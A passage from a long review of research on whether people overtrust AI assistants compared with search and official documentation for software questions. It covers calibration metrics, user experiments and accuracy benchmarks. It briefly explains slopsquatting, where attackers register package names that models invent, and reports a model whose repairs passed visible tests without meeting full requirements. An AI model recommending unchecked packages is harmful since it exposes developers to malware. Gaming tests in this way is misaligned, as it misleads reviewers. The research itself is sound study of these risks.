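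*Expected calibration error* (ECE) deals with this by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the gaps, whichever way they point:

ECE = sum over all groups of (answers in the group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in the group − share right in the group|

Both of the developer's groups are off by 20 points, so her ECE is 0.20. ECE measures the size of these errors but not their direction, so researchers also need to report overconfidence to distinguish overtrust from undertrust.

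Someone who is equally confident in every answer can still have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE), so researchers also need to measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

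The 100-question example has only two levels of confidence, accepting and rejecting. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.625 for assistant users and 0.725 for search users, so search users accept fewer answers and are also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how often people follow advice from how well they tell one case from another. Accepting too many answers and distinguishing poorly between them need different remedies. A general warning might make assistant users reject more answers, but they would reject more right answers too unless they also got better at spotting the wrong ones.

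### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used ECE and AUC to compare people's confidence in AI answers with the models' confidence. They measured a model's confidence as a probability taken from its internal calculations. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

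The study had 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own figure. In the first set of experiments, 122 of them read the explanations that the models normally produced:

| Model and type of question | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
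| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration was much worse than the models', mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. With GPT-4o mini, people's ECE was almost as good as the model's, but their AUC was still only slightly better than guessing. The model's internal probabilities, by contrast, separated right from wrong answers quite well. People's trust can therefore be roughly right overall even when they can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

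In the second set, 179 people read answers that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. For GPT-3.5, the median long explanation had 115 words and the median short one had 34. The briefest version, at about 9 words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident but not better at judging the answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version. Because the researchers varied length deliberately, this is better evidence than the persuasion experiments that readers treat length as a sign of credibility.

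Participants responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings of answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. This was a simulation using existing responses, with cut-offs tuned to the same data, so the benefit in a real product could be smaller.

The overconfidence results need some caution because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which made the set unusually hard. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone with a realistic idea of the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy in the experiment. This objection applies less to the AUC results, since people and models faced the same questions. The models are also several generations old, none of the questions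 asked how to use a software library, and the researchers told the trivia participants not to look anything up. The study had no search condition, so it can't show whether people would have judged search results any better.

### Pages opened, time spent and edits made

Asking people for ratings interrupts their work, whereas logging software can record what they do as they go. The simplest measure is a checking rate:

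checking rate = answers after which the user opens another source ÷ all answers received

Researchers can also record how long people spend on an answer or how much of it they edit. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed records of behaviour are associated with overreliance. They had 77 people use a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a 700-word article, and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip. For the summary and the trip plan, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. For the ranking task, it was how much worse people did with the chatbot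 than without it.

A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and had software group similar stretches. It found 154 groups, of which 54 held up on data set aside for testing, and 18 of those had clearly high or low overreliance. From these the researchers described five patterns:

- In trip planning, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
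- In the article and trip tasks, a spell of reading the task before turning to the chatbot appeared in groups with low overreliance but never in those with high overreliance.
- In the ranking task, heavy reliers went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. Light reliers read its answer first and then ranked the items on their own.
- In the article task, heavy reliers scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while light reliers changed particular words and phrases.
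- In the ranking task, nine heavy reliers paused, questioned the chatbot's answer, and then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern shows why not every sign of doubt should count as verification. One participant discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". This was more likely because the chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, but asking the same assistant again is still a poor substitute for checking another source.

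These patterns are far from a working detector of overreliance. Each appeared in only one or two tasks, and Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model. The study also gave every stretch of behaviour the score for the whole task, so it can't show that errors occurred during the stretches where the patterns appeared. People had 15 minutes per task and might have lost pay if they didn't use the chatbot, so some of the copying may reflect haste or obedience instead of trust.

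Traces of developers' work are just as ambiguous. A developer may open the AWS page without reading the relevant line, or may never open it but test the setting by running the code. Ten minutes spent on an answer can mean careful checking or confusion, and an edit may correct an argument or only rename a variable. Traces are most informative when researchers, or organisations auditing their own tools, also know whether the answer was right.

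### What a fair comparison with search must hold equal

A test of whether people overtrust assistants more than search engines is fair only if assistant users and search users see the same information. Otherwise, a difference in reliance could come from the information rather than from how it is presented.

Accuracy matters even more, because high trust in an accurate tool isn't overtrust. Suppose people are 90% confident in an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and 75% confident in search results that are right 65% of the time. They trust the assistant more, but they undertrust it by 5 points and overtrust search by 10. Comparing trust ratings alone would wrongly suggest that they overtrust the assistant. A high overreliance rate can also mislead. If a tool is right 98 times in 100 and its two errors look exactly like its other answers, a person who accepts every answer has an overreliance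 rate of 100%, because they accepted both errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that when errors follow no pattern people can detect, always following the more accurate party gives the best results.

When overtrust in two sources is compared, both should ideally be wrong on the same questions and in the same way. If they match only in overall accuracy, one might be wrong on the easy questions and the other on the hard ones. Palod and colleagues did something similar when comparing types of explanation, by giving four of their eight problems to every participant. They also made half of the answers wrong, which produces plenty of errors to study but may be far from the error rate people expect of a real product. With a more realistic rate, a study would need many more answers to collect as many errors.

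The label should be the same too, because some people trust an identical text less when they think a machine wrote it. Checking an answer should also take both groups the same effort. If search users can open the AWS page with one click while assistant users have to find it themselves, the study partly measures convenience. Both groups also need the same time limit, reward for being right, and freedom to run code. Running code rarely comes up in the existing research, since 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people without expertise in the task.

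Overreliance is also harder to measure for search, because a results page can contain both right and wrong answers. Researchers must decide what counts as the source's answer, such as the top result or the page the participant finally relies on. Under the second definition, the overreliance rate will not reflect the judgment a participant used in skipping a bad page and picking a good one.

No single experiment can meet all of these conditions and still resemble everyday use. Search includes several sources, visible authors and easy access to the original page, so an experiment that removes them tests the effect of prose rather than the products. Researchers can answer the more practical question of which product leaves developers with more unnoticed errors by comparing real products, provided that they also measure how accurate each one was. Experiments that compare chatbots with search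 among the general public differ considerably in which of these conditions they meet.

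## Accuracy tests: how often answers about software are wrong

The error rate of AI answers about software varies greatly with the question. In tests from 2026, the best models scored about 92 out of 100 on library functions that have never changed and 86 on functions that have. On problems written specifically about changes between versions, the leading models of 2025 failed about half the time. Error rates for search results and official documentation are much harder to find.

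The earliest results are now mainly of historical interest. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025), in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*, gave ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely their answers resembled the ones the askers had accepted. Both models had trouble with frameworks and libraries. But a correct answer can look quite different from the accepted one. Kabir and colleagues had already compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for correctness. Newer tests mostly check answers against the library's real interface or run the code.

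### Interfaces that change between versions

Cipollone and colleagues wrote roughly 125,000 questions on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. For some, they took public code that specifies a library version, hid one call to the library, and had the model fill it in. For others, the model had to name a function from its description or list a function's arguments from memory. They scored answers about functions that stayed the same in every version separately from answers about functions that the libraries' developers had added, removed or altered.

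| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Each score averages four measures, two for choosing the right function and two for getting its arguments right. The gap between functions that have changed and those that haven't can be much wider for listing arguments, the task most like the timeout question. On that task, GPT-5.5 scored 99.0 on SciPy functions that had never changed and 80.1 on those that had.

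When the researchers let three of the models reason at length about PyTorch, scores rose, but the gap between scores on unchanged and changed functions still widened towards the newest releases. Models are improving quickly, though. Given a description of a changed PyTorch function, GPT-5.1 named it correctly 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are newer than any model in the test and may well do better.

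Adding a description of the required function, with its name removed, raised accuracy on the hidden calls by 10 to 20 points. This probably overstates what retrieval would achieve, because the description also revealed what the missing call was for. The researchers also always supplied the right description, whereas a real assistant has to find it.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written code works in a specified version of a library. The researchers gave models 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 libraries, told them which version to use, and ran their code in that version against hidden tests. The best models solved between 48% and 51% of the problems. In one problem, which used version 0.13.0 of the Seaborn library, GPT-4o mini tried to smooth a chart with the argument `bw`, which the library had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.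 Most of the library versions dated from 2021 to 2023, so they were probably in the models' training data, and the models mainly had to distinguish between them.

Retrieving documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%. The retrieval system found only about half of the relevant documents, so some of the remaining failures may have happened because the model never received the right page. Live web search was less reliable. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems without tools and 46.0% as an agent that could search with DuckDuckGo. GPT-4o's rate fell from 49.1% to 23.9%, but searching may not have caused the drop, because the agent also differed from the plain model in other ways.

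Showing GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test and letting it try again helped more than documentation did, raising its success rate to 63.4%. But it passed 76.8% of the tests it could see, so some of its repairs passed the visible test without meeting the full requirements. Code that a developer runs successfully can likewise still contain an error.

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models, most of them small and now old, on 270 software changes taken from release notes. Given only a short description of a change, the models adopted it at least partly in about three-quarters of cases, and 42.55% of that code ran. With the full documentation, 66.36% ran. Prompting the models to reason and check their own work added about 11 percentage points.

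Progress on deprecated functions is harder to judge. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 produced were deprecated. In the test by Cipollone and colleagues, at most 1.1% of GPT-5.5's choices of changed functions existed only in another version. The two figures aren't comparable, because the newer test counts a deprecated function as current if it is still in the documentation. GPT-5.5 got arguments wrong more often. Of the arguments it listed for changed functions, 4% to 6% belonged to another version and a further 6% to 16% appeared in no version, though a few of those may work because some functions accept unlisted arguments.

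### Why accuracy is uneven

Training text contains thousands of programs that use popular, stable functions in the same way, but little about functions that have recently changed. Errors should therefore be most common just after a release, which is also when developers have the most reason to ask. Cipollone and colleagues did find the largest gaps in the latest versions they tested. However, how close those versions were to the models' training cut-offs did not explain the pattern, so the mix of versions in the training text probably matters too.

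A model's knowledge can also be older than its stated cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (2024) introduces the term "effective cutoff" for the date of a model's actual knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia or a tax code. This date can differ greatly from the stated one, partly because a web crawl contains many pages older than the crawl itself and partly because developers remove duplicate pages imperfectly.

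*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates models' knowledge cut-offs by testing them. Cohere states a cut-off of July 2024 for Command R+, but the test found the latest break in the model's knowledge in February 2023. Anthropic states January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the test found breaks in February 2023 and December 2024. The second nearly matches Anthropic's date, while the first suggests that the model's knowledge began to thin out almost two years earlier. When asked for its cut-off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, so asking an assistant how current it is doesn't work well either.

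Rarely used libraries pose a similar problem because models have little public code to learn from. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tests retrieval on four less common Python libraries with 1,017 functions in total. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) summarises the results, reporting accuracy of 0.66 to 0.82 when the retrieved documentation included code examples and 0.22 to 0.39 when it didn't. A page that describes a function without example code may therefore be of limited help to a model.

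Questions about a company's private library should be harder still, since its code and documentation are normally absent from public training text. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) reports that advanced models relying only on prior knowledge could not effectively answer questions about how a whole code project works. But *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026), which tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions about particular projects, found only weak correlations between the models' scores and a project's size or popularity. AI models did the scoring, which may have hidden real differences.

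Published error rates also depend on which questions are asked. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned real ChatGPT conversations into 5,529 factual questions with short answers, more than half of them about APIs and frameworks. It then removed the 2,789 questions that four strong models had all answered correctly and scored 21 models on the rest. GPT-4o got 61.9% of these harder questions right. Because it was one of the four models used for the sorting, it had also answered all the removed questions correctly, so its accuracy over the whole set would be about 81%.

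Retrieving pages through Google improved the scores by an average of 13.2%. All the questions had answers that don't change over time, so this result is weak evidence of how much retrieval helps with questions about new releases. Answers were more often right when the models stated higher confidence, but every model the researchers checked was overconfident.

Some newer tests select problems even more strictly. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes one called VersionExec, which keeps a problem only if GPT-5.4's unaided code fails in the old version of a library, the new version or both. This works well for testing whether retrieval fixes version errors, but scores on such tests don't measure how often everyday answers are wrong.

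### Packages that do not exist

AI models sometimes recommend installing packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave 39,969 programming prompts, half about Python and half about JavaScript, to each of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. He looked up every package name in PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the responses contained at least one invented name.

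In the 2024 study that Churilov repeated, invented names averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The rate is now 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, so the best open models seem to have caught up. Prompts taken from Stack Overflow produced fewer invented names (2.3% to 3.1% of mentions) than prompts written by an AI model (4.8% to 5.4%). This fits the idea that models do better on questions people have already discussed online, although the original prompts may also have been in the training data.

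Churilov's first figures were about a fifth too high. He had compared the names with outdated lists. He had also counted some correct code as wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. None of the models could look anything up. An agent that checked the registry first could avoid many of these mistakes, but Churilov did not test this.

An invented package name is a security risk because almost anyone can publish a package under an unused name. If an attacker publishes malicious code under that name, a developer who runs the assistant's installation command downloads it. This attack is called *slopsquatting*. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several assistants.

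Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting invented package names on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 had appeared in the registries about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, while others may have come from researchers or people reserving names as a precaution. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

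Checking that a package exists doesn't show that it is the right one. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong names that small, locally run models produced were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes. Running the code usually exposes an invented function, but a malicious package may install without an error and do damage when it runs.

### Errors in search results and documentation

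The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, using the AI summaries from 4,326 Google searches. The summaries were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% after Google switched to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, so users were less able to confirm a correct answer by following the links.

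Google disputes these figures. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), a spokesperson told The Deep View that the study "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" known for errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The last objection matters most for developers, since the benchmark consists of general factual questions. The Decoder points out that the test also didn't establish whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results.

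A question posted on a forum may also go unanswered. Abdelaziz (2026), in *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It*, analysed all 54,637 questions posted over ten years on a forum for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain.

| Questions posted in | 2016 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of questions | 4,014 | 873 |
| Never answered | 12% | 31% |
| Answered questions with an accepted answer | 60% | 35% |
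| Median wait for a first answer | 2.3 hours | 12.8 hours |

These figures don't give an error rate, because an accepted answer has the asker's approval but may still be wrong. They also cover only one specialised forum, and others may do better. An unanswered question is less dangerous for trust calibration than a wrong answer, because the developer can see that she still doesn't know. An AI assistant will usually answer the same question, and she then has to judge whether the answer is right.

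The changes that cause errors in models' answers also affect old posts and tutorials. In the three libraries that Cipollone and colleagues studied, between 33% and 71% of functions had changed, appeared or disappeared over the versions covered. A post that is correct for one version can therefore be wrong for another.

Official documentation has gaps too. Kou and Chen (2026), in *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, call many official API documents "obsolete and incomplete". Their system writes documentation from Stack Overflow discussions, and 34.4% of the knowledge in its output was missing from the official pages. This figure measures omissions and doesn't show how often the official pages were wrong.

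Cipollone and colleagues compared the official index of functions with the installed library for every version of three libraries. The two disagreed in ways the researchers could not resolve in 3.4% of entries, ranging from under 1% for SciPy to about 5% for PyTorch. This is a rough indication of how often official documentation directly conflicts with the software. The check covered only whether functions existed and which arguments they took, not explanations, examples or security advice, and all three libraries are unusually well maintained.

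### No test of all three on the same questions

No published test appears to have compared an AI assistant, a search engine and the official documentation on the same developer questions. Misra and colleagues came closest. They had a model write code for the same problems on its own, with documentation and with web search, but they had no human programmers for comparison. Their results show how much documentation helps a model, but don't measure how often developers who read it get the right answer.

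The available percentages aren't comparable because they come from different kinds of material. The 91% for Google's summaries comes from general trivia, the 86% for GPT-5.5 from changed functions in three Python libraries, and the 3.4% for documentation from an index of names and arguments. Any claim that assistants and search are about equally accurate for developers is therefore an assumption.

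## Experiments comparing AI answers with search among general users

Experiments with the general public seem to contradict one another. In one, an AI tool's mistake led about half its users to choose the wrong car, while nearly everyone using a search engine chose correctly. In another, people read identical texts presented as either AI search or ordinary search, and trusted the AI version no more than the ordinary one, and perhaps slightly less.

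Both results can be true, because AI tools differ from search engines in their label, the form of their answers, the effort needed to check those answers, and the mistakes in them. The word "AI" could make people a little more suspicious while a ready-made answer makes them less likely to notice an error.

### When the AI tool is wrong

For *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) recruited 90 people online in the United States in spring 2023 and asked them to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants had to pick which of two sport utility vehicles had more cargo space for its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered unaided in prose, without links.

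In the first four tasks, which involved popular vehicles, AI users chose correctly 95.3% of the time and search users 92.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users took 1.6 minutes per task, about half the 3.4 minutes search users took.

The researchers picked the fifth task because the AI tool tended to get it wrong. GPT-3.5 often gave the 2020 Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On this task, 93% of search users chose correctly, compared with 47% of AI users.

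Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 27 received a wrong answer to the fifth task, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle, an overreliance rate of 100%. The other 24 received accurate information and all chose correctly. None of the 27 went back to ask about a single vehicle or measurement. Most people who were misled after one query had pasted in the question verbatim, while those who got a correct answer from one query tended to rephrase it.

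Although the AI tool had just misled half of its users, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, mostly at 4 or 5 out of 5. The experiment is therefore not evidence that people trust AI more than search.

The search users did not face the same mistake, however. Their search engine often led them to comparison pages that listed the dimensions of both vehicles, and nobody knows whether they would have rejected a page with the wrong figure. The 46-percentage-point gap therefore reflects the search users' better information as well as any difference in judgment. This hardly matters to someone choosing between the two products, because the AI tool left more people with an error they hadn't noticed. But the result doesn't show whether people judge AI answers less critically than web pages.

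Xu, Feng and Chen (2023), in *ChatGPT vs. Google*, found a similar pattern when they gave 48 people ChatGPT and 47 people Google for three search tasks:

| Average score out of 10 | ChatGPT | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task 1 | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| Task 2 | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Task 3 | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| All three | 8.55 | 8.77 |

ChatGPT and Google users had nearly the same average accuracy overall, but ChatGPT users did better on one task and much worse on another. ChatGPT users also reported higher trust, according to the literature review in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026). Higher trust without higher accuracy suggests that they overtrusted ChatGPT relative to Google.

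The same review describes an experiment closer to a comparison with documentation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people check claims using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. People given explanations worked faster than those given passages and were about as accurate overall, but wrong explanations lowered their accuracy.

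Checking less doesn't always hurt performance. Yazan and colleagues also cite a large comparison by Kaiser and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites than Google users but performed no worse.

### The same text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same and varied what people believed about its origin. They collected Google's AI summaries for nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. In spring 2024 they showed these to 4,927 people chosen to resemble the US adult population.

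One group of 814 participants saw the answers without links and was told that generative AI had created them. Another group of 842 saw the same text formatted as a featured snippet, the short extract that Google shows above its regular results, and was told that AI had not created it. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

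The ordinary-search version scored 0.043 points higher on trust and 0.141 points higher on willingness to share the answer with a friend. Li and Aral conclude that people trust AI search less, but the difference in trust could easily be chance. As a check, they simulated 500 random reassignments of participants to groups, and 27% produced a difference in trust at least as large as the original. Only 2.4% did so for willingness to share, so the evidence for that difference is stronger. The main analysis probably overstated its certainty about trust because it treated each person's nine ratings as separate observations.

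Labeling an answer as AI-generated lowers trust very slightly or not at all, which is good evidence that the label alone does not make people trust the answer more.

The experiment provides less evidence about overtrust, since most of the answers were not deliberately made right or wrong. Two contained errors when the researchers collected them. The one on fighting inflation included measures against deflation, such as raising government spending, and the one on vaccines misreported an age range from its source. Inflation was the only topic on which the AI label significantly lowered trust, and both topics were among the three on which it lowered willingness to share. With only nine topics, this may be coincidence, but the label might make people slightly more alert to errors.

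People who worked in technology trusted the AI answers more than other participants did, as did people with college degrees and frequent users of AI. This is relevant to developers, but the evidence is limited because only about 16% of the sample worked in technology, or roughly 130 people in the AI group and 120 in the ordinary-search group. The finding also doesn't show that technology workers trusted AI answers more than search results, since it only compares them with other participants.

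### Links and coloured warnings

Other groups in the same experiment saw the AI answers with added features. Links to sources raised trust by 0.091 points, a difference that remained in the check with simulated groups. Li and Aral replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, which made no detectable difference to trust.

Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each answer but made only about one extra click for every three answers, so they probably left most links unopened. This fits the idea that links make an answer look well supported even when readers don't use them to check it. But the rise in trust was small, and a single bad link is easy to miss. Links had less effect on people who worked in technology.

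Coloured highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points. Orange marked statements that other online sources contradicted, and green marked statements with a valid source. People trusted answers less when they had only orange marks than when they had both colours. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it signals high or low confidence. However, no group saw green marks alone, so the orange marks could account for the whole drop. Lower trust would also be appropriate if the statements marked orange are doubtful.

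Spatharioti and colleagues tested a similar warning in a second car experiment, but measured people's choices as well as their ratings. They gave 120 people a tool built on GPT-3, an older model that let the researchers see the probability it assigned to each number in an answer. One group saw plain text. Another saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining numbers in green. The last of the three tasks was again one the tool often got wrong.

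| Group | Correct choices on the last task | Reliability rating, out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Both kinds of highlighting at least doubled accuracy, but the differences in ratings were not statistically significant. In an experiment with hotel reviews, Schemmer and colleagues also found a change in reliance that did not show up in trust ratings.

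People who saw coloured numbers did better mainly because they asked follow-up questions. Among those who first asked for a full comparison of the two vehicles, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second task, when the answer was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the last task. In the plain-text group, only 2 of 19 such people asked a useful follow-up question on either task.

The experiment's conditions made the warning more likely to help. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so a second question would usually expose the mistake, whereas a real assistant might repeat it. A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong number, which would then appear in green. Even under these conditions, about half of the people who could have benefited from a follow-up question didn't ask one.

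### The same text as a conversation or an article

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the form of an answer affects people's ability to spot errors. Its two experiments, with 1,222 people in total, presented the same general-knowledge information in three ways: a chatbot typing out its answer, a voice assistant, and an encyclopedia entry. On half the topics, the text contained false statements or contradicted itself.

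In both experiments, participants were worse at telling accurate texts from inaccurate ones with the voice assistant than with the encyclopedia. With the typed chat, they did significantly worse than with the encyclopedia only in the second experiment. Typed conversation probably also makes errors somewhat harder to notice, but the evidence is weaker than for speech.

In the second experiment, some participants saw the names ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia, while others saw unbranded versions. The names made no difference to how credible people found the information. People found the typed chat about as easy to process as the encyclopedia entry, which counts against processing fluency as the reason for the difference between them. The chat felt more like interacting with an intelligent being, with an average rating of 3.53 out of 7 compared with 2.56 for the encyclopedia. This fits better with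 the idea that people carry over habits from human conversation, although participants only watched a recording of the chat and could not reply.

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish, two true and two false. One of the false texts promoted urine therapy. Depending on the group, the texts appeared as a ChatGPT conversation, an online article or a forum post. People could generally tell true from false, but both the ChatGPT and the forum format made the false texts more credible.

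If this result holds for more than two false texts, the problem may be conversation in general rather than AI. Search users might still encounter it, because a search for a programming question often leads to a forum. Both experiments compared chat with an encyclopedia entry or an article, which resembles a page of official documentation more than a list of search results. The experiments are therefore better evidence for choosing documentation over a chatbot than for choosing a search engine over one.

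### When checking takes one click

In the car experiments, AI users could check answers only with the tool itself. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people a chatbot and a web search button side by side, and allowed them to use any other source. Participants answered six multiple-choice trivia questions, each shown with an answer and links from a chatbot built on GPT-4.1. Three of these answers were right and three were wrong. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages participants visited.

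Many people still relied on the chatbot's wrong answers. After adjusting for other factors, participants' odds of answering correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the individual. Eighty-two visited ordinary websites on all six questions, while sixty-three never did. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". The chatbot's own links accounted for only about 1% of the ordinary web pages participants visited.

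People who visited a larger number of ordinary websites did not answer more accurately, but the choice of questions may explain this. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia created a legal basis for access, while the researchers counted 2009, for France, as correct. Participants who searched could easily find pages that seemed to confirm the mistake. A developer might similarly find ten old posts that all recommend `connectTimeout`.

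Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so it can't show whether people with search alone would have done better. A study of medical questions by Kim and colleagues included a group without AI. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people with AI who could also search the web checked less and were less accurate than that group. The size of such a difference depends on how often the AI is wrong, so it can't be applied directly to a more accurate assistant.

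Yazan and colleagues also gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one that began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. It raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that increase fell just short of statistical significance. Warmth did not significantly change accuracy, so it seems to have made people more likely to agree in general rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

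### Label, form and effort

The experiments differ in how many features they changed at once:

| Comparison | AI label | Form of the answer | Means of checking | Accuracy of the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI tool or search engine for cars (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| ChatGPT or Google (Xu and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Changed | Changed |
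| AI or ordinary-search label (Li and Aral) | Changed | Nearly the same | Same | Same |
| Chat or encyclopedia (Anderl and colleagues) | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
| Chat, article or forum (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero) | Changed | Changed | Same | Same |
| Warm or neutral chatbot (Yazan and colleagues) | Same | Changed in tone | Same | Same |

Trust barely changed when experiments varied little more than the label. When they also varied the form, false information seemed more credible in some experiments, but not all. The gap was much larger in the car experiment, where the two groups also received different information. That gap is therefore probably due more to the AI tool's mistake, and to people's failure to check it, than to any special trust in AI.

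AI users may have skipped checking partly because it meant extra work after they had already received a complete answer. Search users had to open a page or read several extracts to get an answer, so they saw some of the evidence on the way.

But effort can't fully explain why people skip checks. In the trivia experiment, a web search took one click, yet almost a third of the participants never visited an ordinary website. Showing numbers in red gave people a reason to ask a second question about a car without making it any easier to ask. People may skip checks largely because nothing in an answer suggests that this particular one needs checking.

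In *Trusting the Search*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024) had 21 people look up health questions with both Google and a version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web. On a 5-point scale, participants rated their trust in ChatGPT's information at 4.05 on average and in Google's at 3.77. If trust depended only on whether an answer was labeled as AI, ChatGPT should have scored the same as Google or lower.

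The form of the answers may have affected trust more than the label did. In interviews, participants praised ChatGPT's clear structure and direct answers, and 10 of the 21 mentioned the amount of commercial content on Google. One participant said words such as "maybe" lowered their trust, while another distrusted answers that sounded too certain. Sun and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the higher trust in ChatGPT may have been deserved. Despite that trust, participants rated their intention to use ChatGPT for health searches at 3.52, about the same as the 3.57 for Google.

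In a larger survey experiment, reported in *A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025), participants instead rated Google as more functional and reliable than ChatGPT. They rated the two as equally helpful. A reminder that ChatGPT can give incorrect information had no measurable effect on trust.

The results go in both directions, so there is little support for the claim that people generally trust AI answers more than search results. There is better evidence that people often fail to notice when an AI answer is wrong, and that their trust ratings don't reflect the errors they missed.

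### How far the results apply to developers

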